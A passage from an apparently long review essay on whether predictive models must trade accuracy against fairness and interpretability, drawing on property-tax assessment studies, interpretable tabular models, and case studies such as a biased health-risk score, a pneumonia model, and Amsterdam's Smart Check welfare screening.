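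Corruption and legal limits explain some of this, but the main cause is poor information. Suppose two houses have the same floor area, but one is run-down and worth $100,000 while the other is worth $300,000. An assessor who knows only the floor area values both at $200,000. If the tax rate is 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper house's value and 0.67% of the other's. If the assessor learns about the condition of the houses and revises the estimates to $120,000 and $280,000, the owners pay 1.2% and 0.93%. The average percentage error falls from 67% to 13%, and the tax is much closer to proportional.

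The researchers ran two experiments to see how often this happens. In the first, they built two simple linear models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three features of each property, such as its size and age, and the other added all the remaining features available for that county, between 1 and 12 of them. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

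In the second experiment, the researchers started from the counties' own assessments and added public census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race. The experiment covered 1,619 counties in states that do not cap increases in assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other 9 one improved while the other got worse.

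These proportions exclude every county where at least one of the measures showed no clear change. That was more than half of the counties in the first experiment and 85% in the second, so in most counties, adding census data would not clearly improve both measures. Still, the researchers searched a very large number of places for trade-offs and found only ten, some of which may be false positives.

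Nothing guarantees that accuracy and fairness will rise together. The paper derives a formula for one pair of measures. If models $A$ and $B$ have the same average prediction, the gain in fairness from switching to $B$ is proportional to

$$\big(\text{Var}_B-\text{Var}_A\big)+\big(\text{MSE}_A-\text{MSE}_B\big),$$

where $\text{Var}$ measures how spread out a model's predictions are and $\text{MSE}$ is its average squared error. If the more accurate model also spreads its predictions out, as in the example of the two houses, fairness must improve. If it bunches them together, fairness can get worse. Adding census data tended to lower the assessments of cheap homes and raise those of expensive ones, which spread them out.

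Appeals can make property tax assessments more accurate but less fair. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 house at $110,000 and a $300,000 house at $330,000. Both assessments are 10% too high, so the tax is still proportional. If only the owner of the expensive house appeals, and the county corrects that assessment to $300,000, the assessments become more accurate on average but the tax becomes regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023.

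The findings depend on defining fairness as every owner paying the same share of their home's value, which means a perfectly accurate assessor would also be perfectly fair. Perfectly accurate predictions can still violate selection parity. The researchers give this as one reason why their results differ from those of other studies. They suggest that the results might carry over to other taxes on wealth, but do not claim the same for lending or sentencing.

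Sale prices can also be unfair. The paper cites research in which appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods as much as 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. Matching assessments to sale prices would reproduce that gap. The researchers argue that doing so would still help, because homeowners in these neighbourhoods currently pay too much tax even relative to their homes' low sale prices. With census data, assessments fell on average in areas where more than about 30% of residents are Black.

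The researchers caution that a county can improve both measures at once because current assessments are so poor, and that trade-offs may be more common among assessors who already use good data and methods. Few assessors do, and in a 2019 survey, which may not be representative, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. The most common reason for not using them was that respondents believed existing methods work at least as well, and about a quarter of respondents said the predictions would be hard to explain to taxpayers.

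### How accurate interpretable models are

The evidence on interpretability comes mostly from benchmarks. Billa and colleagues tested sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for classifying cases, with some types of model in both lists. Their results show how much accuracy depends on which interpretable model a developer picks, but not how much accuracy the developer loses by avoiding opaque models, because they compared the interpretable methods only with each other.

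For predicting numbers, the choice of model mattered a lot. Explainable boosting machines, which are generalized additive models that learn the curve for each variable from many small trees, did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not significantly worse. Linear models did worst. Dropping variables from a linear model with a standard technique called the lasso made it simpler without significantly reducing its accuracy.

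For classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly worse, but the ranking of the other methods changed from one dataset to the next. A dataset's size, number of features and class overlap did not predict which method would do best, so a developer has to try several. Decision trees built by an algorithm that searches for the best small tree were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

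*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports scores for interpretable and opaque models on seven datasets. The table shows two familiar interpretable models alongside XGBoost, a widely used opaque method that combines many decision trees. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, which is higher when a model finds more of the cases in each class and raises fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 1.

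| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Customers who leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Spam email | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Ratings of cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The better of the two interpretable models comes within 0.03 of XGBoost on the datasets about income, customers and credit. On the other four datasets, the gap ranges from about 0.04 to 0.19. This fits Rudin's argument that simple models do well when outcomes are noisy, as outcomes in people's lives usually are, but seven datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

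The table also shows how easy it is to exaggerate a trade-off. A developer who tried only logistic regression on the car ratings would report a loss of more than 0.6, while one who also tried a decision tree would report 0.04.

Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, almost matches XGBoost on most of these datasets, including the gestures, where it scores 0.634. It is a neural network with an added layer that breaks its internal signals into separate features. The researchers then look for a short rule to describe the records that activate each feature most strongly, such as people under 21 who work fewer than 25 hours a week. But they find these rules after training, and the rules often cover only some of those records. Some features get no rule at all. A person would have to inspect 19 features on average to follow one credit decision, and the model scores no better on that dataset than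 logistic regression. Counting such a model as interpretable makes the trade-off look smaller than it would under a stricter definition.

A much larger health dataset produced almost no gap. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine, with opaque models on survey data, using 88,413 people for testing. In one comparison, the interpretable model scored 0.8430 and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of less than 0.005 as unimportant. They attribute high reported accuracy in this field to features that reveal the outcome rather than to the type of model. The interpretable model took a tenth of a second to score the whole test set, while the best opaque model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

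### Interpretable versions of tabular foundation models

That slower model, TabICL, is a *tabular foundation model*. Its developers train a large neural network in advance on many artificial tables. A user gives it a table of labelled records and a new case, and gets a prediction without further training. These models are now among the most accurate for tables of moderate size, which raises the standard that interpretable models have to meet.

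Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a newer version, TabICLv2, to build a more readable predictor called TICL³. They first fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new person, they find the 400 training records most similar to that person's in the foundation model's internal representation, then fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those records. Adding the two models gives a linear rule for that person, and its coefficients determine the final scores.

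They tested it on four collections of classification datasets, 386 evaluations in all. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
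| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

TICL³ trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points on average and beats CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, in 266 of the 386 evaluations. Explainable boosting machines stay within 2 points of CatBoost but fall as much as 5 points behind TabICLv2. Logistic regression trails TabICLv2 by 6 to 11 points. The researchers used at most 1,600 training records per dataset. Small samples tend to favour simpler models, so the gaps might be wider with more data.

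The explanations are also incomplete because they show how each feature contributes to the score under the person's own rule, but not how the features affected the choice of similar records or the coefficients. A feature with a coefficient of zero can still change the prediction. A bank using TICL³ might tell an applicant that her postcode contributed nothing to her score, even though a different postcode would have led to a different rule and perhaps a different decision.

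On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding individual corrections, which give each person a separate rule, raised this to 89.9%. Such a model could help a doctor understand one patient's score, but not patients who want to know in advance how a hospital will ration dialysis, because each patient's rule does not exist until the hospital enters that patient's data.

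*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a method for explaining predictions by pointing to past cases. It replaces the last stage of TabICL with a weighted average of recorded outcomes, in which more similar cases get more weight. If the cases with the outcome carry 70% of the weight, the predicted probability is 70%. Across 55 datasets, the main version of the method was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a single TabICL model and 83.3% for a combination of several.

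This version loses very little accuracy, but it is also only slightly easier to understand, because it spreads its weight over the equivalent of about 29% of the training cases. With 1,000 past patients, a doctor would have to look through almost 300. When the researchers limited the model to the 5 most similar cases, accuracy fell to 81.3%. The accuracy lost by making this model interpretable therefore depends on how many cases a person is willing to inspect.

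The researchers also checked whether the similar cases made sense. In a dataset on diabetes, the five nearest cases resembled each patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, which are major risk factors. The model was right for 75.3% of 154 test patients, compared with 68.8% for a standard method that judges similarity from the raw data. A doctor could inspect the five cases but could not follow the calculation that selected them.

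All of these measurements used tabular data, so they don't show how much performance a language model would lose if it were built to be interpretable from the start. Interpretability research on language models has concentrated on finding readable features inside models after training, and XNNTab takes its technique from that research.

### Whether a frontier exists and whether anyone is on it

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from mixing two questions. The first is whether the best available models form a Pareto frontier, where improving on one measure means doing worse on another. The second is whether the model an institution uses now, or the one researchers start from, is on that frontier. A frontier can exist even if every county assessor in the country uses a model far below it.

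San Jose's housing inspections show the difference. On past records, the precision of the new model was 30% higher than that of the city's existing system for ranking buildings. Adjusting the model for fairness changed its precision by less than 1 percentage point. There may be a small trade-off between the adjusted and unadjusted models, but a city that replaced its old system with the adjusted model should find more violations than before. (Rodolfa and colleagues do not report how unequal the old system was, so the comparison does not show whether fairness would improve as well.)

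Benchmark curves can mislead in a similar way. On Adult, the network that Rahman and colleagues trained without a penalty was 84.9% accurate, while Elhadri and colleagues list other models that reach about 87%, although on different splits of the data. If a developer switched to one of those models, it might meet a fairness constraint and still be more accurate than the original network. The better model would have its own trade-off, but judging by the weaker one would make the choice between accuracy and fairness look harsher than it is.

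The measured trade-off between accuracy and interpretability also changes as new models are built. Explainable boosting machines are only slightly less accurate than CatBoost on most of the collections that Eisenberg and colleagues tested. The gap was wider with TabICLv2, and TICL³ closed much of it, at least for people who accept its kind of explanation. A finding of "no trade-off" can therefore become outdated when someone builds a better opaque model, as can a finding of a large trade-off when someone builds a better interpretable one.

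An institution below the frontier may still face hard choices. About one in five assessors' offices in the 2019 survey said they lacked the money or expertise for statistical models. And if a county has to raise the same total in taxes, making assessments both more accurate and fairer means higher bills for owners whose homes it had undervalued.

Showing that a model is below the frontier is also much easier than showing that it is on it, because one alternative that does better on both measures is enough. Failing to find one proves little unless the search was wide and included new data as well as new algorithms. A county that kept adjusting a model with the same three features might well conclude that it had to choose between accuracy and fairness, when recording a few more facts about each house would have improved both.

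## Case reports of models that learned from misleading data

Researchers measure accuracy against the outcomes recorded in benchmarks and agency records, and they can rarely check those outcomes against anything better. In a few cases they could, because they had medical tests, experts who knew the field, or staff who reinvestigated the same applications. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether decision-makers lose anything they care about when measured accuracy falls.

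### A health programme that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes for patients with complex needs, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial risk scores to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these scores, using a hospital's records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45%.

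The score used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, spending that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But their health differed. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The score did not reflect this because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport and childcare, and to patients' relations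 with their doctors.

To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. So the researchers also trained three new models on the same features, each with a different label, to find out what a hospital could achieve in practice. The table describes the top 3% of patients according to each model:

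| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of these three models, the one that selects the most Black patients is the most accurate when judged by chronic conditions. It captures about a quarter less of total spending, so there appears to be a trade-off when the models are judged by spending. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, so a count of chronic conditions is closer to its purpose, though still a rough measure. Fazelpour's advice to inspect the label before debating a trade-off draws on this case.

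Requiring selection parity would have made things worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so the model trained on total spending selected roughly 3.6% of Black patients and 2.9% of white patients. To equalise these rates, the hospital would have had to select fewer Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions selected about 6.7% of Black patients and 2.5% of white patients, which is further from parity but closer to matching patients' needs.

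Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the same features and training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and as of 2019 the company had not put the change into use.

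### The loan example with corrected records

The bank in the earlier loan example may have a similar problem. Based on its records, 15 applicants in group B have a 0.4 chance of repaying. Suppose their real chance is 0.8 and the records are wrong, perhaps because a debt collector logged late payments in their neighbourhood as defaults.

| Rule | Approved (A / B) | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
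|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 90 loans | 60 / 30 | 73.75% | 70.75% |
| Equal shares, 90 loans | 45 / 45 | 67.75% | 70.75% |
| Everyone with a true chance of 0.8 | 60 / 45 | 72.25% | 75.25% |
| Equal shares, 120 loans | 60 / 60 | 69.25% | 72.25% |

When the bank could make only 90 loans, approving equal shares of each group seemed, on its records, to lower accuracy by 6 percentage points. Actual accuracy does not change, because the bank is swapping applicants who are equally likely to repay. If it can lend more, it should approve all 105 good risks, which raises accuracy to 75.25% and narrows the gap in approval rates from 30 points to 15. The bank could not discover this from its records, because the better rule scores lower on them than the original one.

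Correcting the records does not remove the whole trade-off. To close the remaining gap by lending to 60 people in each group, the bank would have to approve 15 applicants whose true chance is 0.3, and it would lose 3 points. Errors can also make the trade-off look smaller than it is. If the 15 misrecorded applicants had a true chance of 0.2, the bank would lose 9 points instead of 6 by making 90 loans in equal shares. Under the theorems on biased labels, a constraint is guaranteed to recover the best rule only if strong assumptions hold, so a bank that suspects its records are wrong has to find out in which direction.

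Published cases do not show how common such errors are. Researchers are more likely to write up a model if they find something wrong with it, and few outsiders obtain a commercial model's inputs, predictions and outcomes together. The problem may well be widespread in American health care, since Obermeyer and colleagues report that an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used scores was based on how well they predicted cost. This evaluation does not show how often credit or hiring records are misleading.

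### Asthma in the pneumonia data

The pneumonia model that Lipton and London interpret differently came from a project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still rejected them, for reasons that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

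Another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, revealed the misleading pattern about asthma. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about it. Besides the more aggressive treatment, they suggested another explanation, that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to a doctor sooner.

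The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network's error about asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and been rated low-risk as a result. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. With the methods of the time, they accepted lower measured accuracy for the sake of safety.

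Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalized additive model with a few pairwise interactions. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than boosted trees (0.849), random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Caruana says the model matched the best of the old neural networks, so by then requiring interpretability did not reduce predictive performance on these data.

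The new model could be read as 56 graphs. They showed the asthma pattern again and two patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The rule-learning program had been readable too, but it had never learned a rule about chest pain. Reading one model can therefore miss problems in another trained on the same data.

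An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change would probably make the model less accurate on the records but better for deciding whom to admit. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care should keep the graph as it is. So whether the lost accuracy matters depends on what the prediction is for.

Predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86, and the graphs do not show why. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67 and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they add that the jump at 86 could be an artefact of the model. A doctor would need other evidence before editing either jump.

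In the original case, nobody could inspect how the neural network made its predictions, so the claim that it had learned the asthma pattern is an inference, though a strong one because every readable model learned it. The project never used the network on patients, so nobody knows how many it would have harmed.

### Manholes in New York

In the pneumonia case, experts used a readable model to find a pattern they should not act on. Experts can also use such a model to improve the data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked with New York's power company, Con Edison, on predicting manhole fires and explosions. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the nineteenth century.

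Rudin reports that when the dataset was held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the company's engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and Rudin recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem. This improved predictions significantly, and the team's most accurate models were sparse ones built from features that were meaningful to the engineers.

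The set inequality still holds for each version of the dataset. But a readable model can help a team improve the dataset, and even a constrained model trained on the new version can then beat the best model trained on the old one. A comparison of algorithms on a fixed benchmark cannot measure this benefit.

The evidence is Rudin's account of her own project, and no other team gave the same engineers an opaque model to comment on. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool for profiling manholes, which the team used to remove outliers and falsely predictive features. (A feature would be falsely predictive if, for example, crews recorded it only after a fire.) Engineers might have caught some of the errors by using such profiles, even if an opaque model had produced the ranking.

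### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to screen welfare applications in place of caseworkers. Caseworkers decide which applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to be interpretable, fair and more accurate than the caseworkers, and to flag fewer people.

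The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them. The journalists' findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and in a technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the type of model that did best in Billa and colleagues' benchmark of interpretable methods. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on data from 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. If staff had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn the same bias. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally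 flagged about 7% of people.

The city defined fairness as an equal *false positive share*, meaning that the people wrongly flagged should make up the same proportion of every group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
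| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases had the label "investigation worthy". Because these base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity implies that the model can't have both equal error rates and equal reliability across the two groups unless it makes no errors.

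The city then tried the model on about a year of recent applications, which experts rechecked without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Caseworkers had a different bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

The team reweighted the training data to correct the model. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share between the two groups. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the pilot in the Dutch Algorithm Register, promised more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics,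 better selection and fewer needless investigations.

Reweighting widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the reliability of a flag. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants; the model had already wrongly flagged parents more often. The theorems rule out satisfying every fairness measure at once, but they leave room to improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates them when it calls such shifts between measures mathematically guaranteed. On the city's own figures, perfect predictions would eliminate all three gaps in wrongful flags and cut the gap in flagging from 18 points to 13, so part of the city's difficulty was that its model predicted poorly.

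In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, which would fit a model trained on data where half the cases were positive. The city could easily have changed that threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but some of it may have been chance, since so few applications were divided among several groups.

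These figures have a weakness because privacy law required the city to run the journalists' tests itself and give them only totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

The readable model helped outsiders examine the system, but analysts found the bias by counting errors in each group. They could have done the same with an opaque model, as Krishnan's argument about the black box problem would suggest. Neither account identifies a single feature like asthma that an expert could have corrected by hand.

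In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but his team had wanted about another year to refine it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objects that going back to them was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

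### Disagreements that better data would not settle

Obermeyer and colleagues compared labels for choosing which patients to enrol in the health programme, which had places for 1.3% of their sample. The patients with the highest predicted spending accounted for 10.0% of all spending and 4.7% of active chronic conditions. Those with the worst predicted health accounted for 6.7% of spending and 7.6% of conditions. The researchers call spending a reasonable label, because the programme exists partly to save money. A hospital that cares about both savings and illness therefore has to weigh one against the other, however good its records are.

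The conflict may be milder than it appears from those figures. Such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable spending is a better guide to savings than total spending. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total spending.

In Amsterdam, the main disagreement was about whether to screen applicants this way at all. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022, two months before the city's team found bias in the first model, the council asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city wanted to keep welfare affordable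 and to spare people the debts that come from having to repay benefits.

A more accurate model would have partly served both sides, because it would have sent investigators to fewer innocent people. But greater accuracy would not have settled how many needless investigations are acceptable for each improper claim prevented, or which groups' burdens to equalise. The city corrected for nationality but never checked whether its model treated parents differently.

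The city also had options beyond Smart Check and the caseworkers. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalls a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If that algorithm made a mistake, someone might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

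## Experiments with people who use model predictions

Amsterdam's caseworkers and the model the city built to replace their screening tended to wrongly flag different groups of people. Someone who knew which errors each tended to make might have combined the two and done better than either. The argument that a less accurate model can lead to better decisions depends on this possibility. Researchers have tested parts of that argument with several thousand people, most of them hired online for a few minutes' work.

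### How joint accuracy differs from model accuracy

Suppose a model is right in a share $a$ of cases. The person who uses it corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes, but also overrules a share $w$ of its correct predictions. If there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of the resulting decisions is

$$a(1-w)+(1-a)c.$$

The person improves on the model only if $(1-a)c$ is greater than $aw$. If the model is right 90% of the time, she has to correct its mistakes at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils its correct predictions. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 99. She can do this only if she has some way to recognise the mistakes.

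For example, suppose a loan officer is right about 80% of applicants when she decides alone. Her bank is choosing between two models that it tested on 200 applicants, 60 of them self-employed. The first model is right about 180 applicants, and its 20 mistakes follow no pattern. The second is right about only 172, but 24 of its 28 mistakes concern the self-employed, whose incomes the bank's records describe badly.

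| Who decides | First model (scattered mistakes) | Second model (mistakes mostly about the self-employed) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 86% |
| Officer alone | 80% | 80% |
| Officer for the self-employed, model for the rest | 87% | 92% |

With the second model, the officer is right about 48 of the 60 self-employed applicants and the model is right about 136 of the other 140, which makes 184 out of 200, or 92%. Dividing the work this way with the first model would give worse results than using that model alone, because it is right about 90% of the self-employed and she is right about only 80%. She therefore does best by following the first model every time, which gives 90%. The joint result is 2 percentage points better with the second model, even though that model is less accurate on its own.

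The bank could easily lose this advantage. It would do better with the first model if the officer forgets the pattern and takes over fewer than 40 of the 60 applications, or if she takes over all 60 but is right about fewer than 44. The bank could reduce the risk of her forgetting by sending every application from a self-employed person directly to her.

### Whether people learn where a model fails

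In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn when a system's recommendations are likely to be wrong. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game about finding defective objects on an assembly line. A system called Marvin made a recommendation for each object. Workers who accepted it earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing. At these rates, accepting makes sense only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

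Each version of the game had 25 workers. On average, they came closer to the best strategy as they played more rounds. They scored higher when Marvin's mistakes could be described by one combination of two features (such as red squares) than by two such combinations (such as red squares and small circles). Their scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features.

Irregular mistakes were harder to learn. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the pattern and usually wrong inside it, and the share of workers choosing the best action rose over time. In another version, Marvin was also wrong 15% of the time outside the pattern, and the share stayed close to 50%. But workers in that version had little to gain by trusting Marvin, because accepting a recommendation with an 85% chance of being right earned them 1 cent on average.

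The game shows that equally accurate systems can lead to different joint results, which is one part of the loan example. The researchers did not test the other part, that people can do better with the less accurate system. They argue that a negligible loss of model accuracy can often bring a larger gain for the team, but they did not measure this. They also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may make the patterns look easier to learn than they were.

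Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, came closer to testing the sacrifice itself, but with simulated users instead of people. A correct decision earns the user 1 and a wrong one costs her $\beta$. She can also ignore the model and solve the case herself, at a cost of $\lambda$ in effort, and she is then right with probability $s$. It pays her to accept a prediction whenever the model's confidence in it is at least

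$$s-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

In the main tests, the user never made mistakes, $\lambda$ was 0.5 and $\beta$ was 1, so she accepted any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.75. Below that level she ignored the model, so its accuracy there didn't affect her. A developer could therefore allow more mistakes on those cases in exchange for fewer on the cases where she relied on the model.

This worked on an artificial dataset the researchers designed to illustrate the idea. A linear model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, but the user's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. They also tried two types of model on each of four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths among hospital patients), and the user's actual payoff fell in all eight cases.

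The retrained models usually did better on the measure they were trained to improve, a payoff calculated from the probability the model gives to the correct answer. But on the reoffending data and one of the credit datasets, that payoff was exactly 0.5, which is what the user would earn by solving every case herself. Those models had apparently become so unsure of every prediction that she would never use them. The researchers then searched exhaustively through simple two-feature models, and on new cases from the real datasets the gain in actual payoff was never more than 0.007. This is weak support for deliberately giving up accuracy, at least when the user never makes mistakes.

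Developers can also help users without changing the model. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well the model performs on particular subgroups, so that they don't have to discover its weak points by trial and error. In the loan example, the bank would tell the officer how well the model performs on self-employed applicants. Such descriptions are also useful when developers update a model, since what users have learned about it may then be out of date. Evidence on which patterns of error people handle best is still scarce, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared them.

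### Explanations and misplaced reliance

An explanation might also help people recognise a model's mistakes, for instance by showing that a prediction depends on something irrelevant. In one early experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with a model that explained its predictions, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight studies of this sort. In each, people did better with the model's help than without it, but not as well as the model did alone.

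They then ran their own experiments with 1,626 people, choosing questions on which the model and the participants were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the prediction. For the review tasks, the researchers paid bonuses for scores higher than anyone could reach just by following the model.

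On all three tasks, people who saw only the model's recommendation and confidence score were more accurate than either the model or people working alone. On the beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

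The book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged a review, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from such obvious mistakes to rely on the model less.

These explanations were either post-hoc or written by people, so the experiments don't show how people would do with a model that is readable from the start. They do show that people can outperform a model without anyone having to simplify it. A confidence score was enough, and many opaque models can produce one. (The researchers had to adjust their neural network's scores first, because they were a poor guide to how often it was right.)

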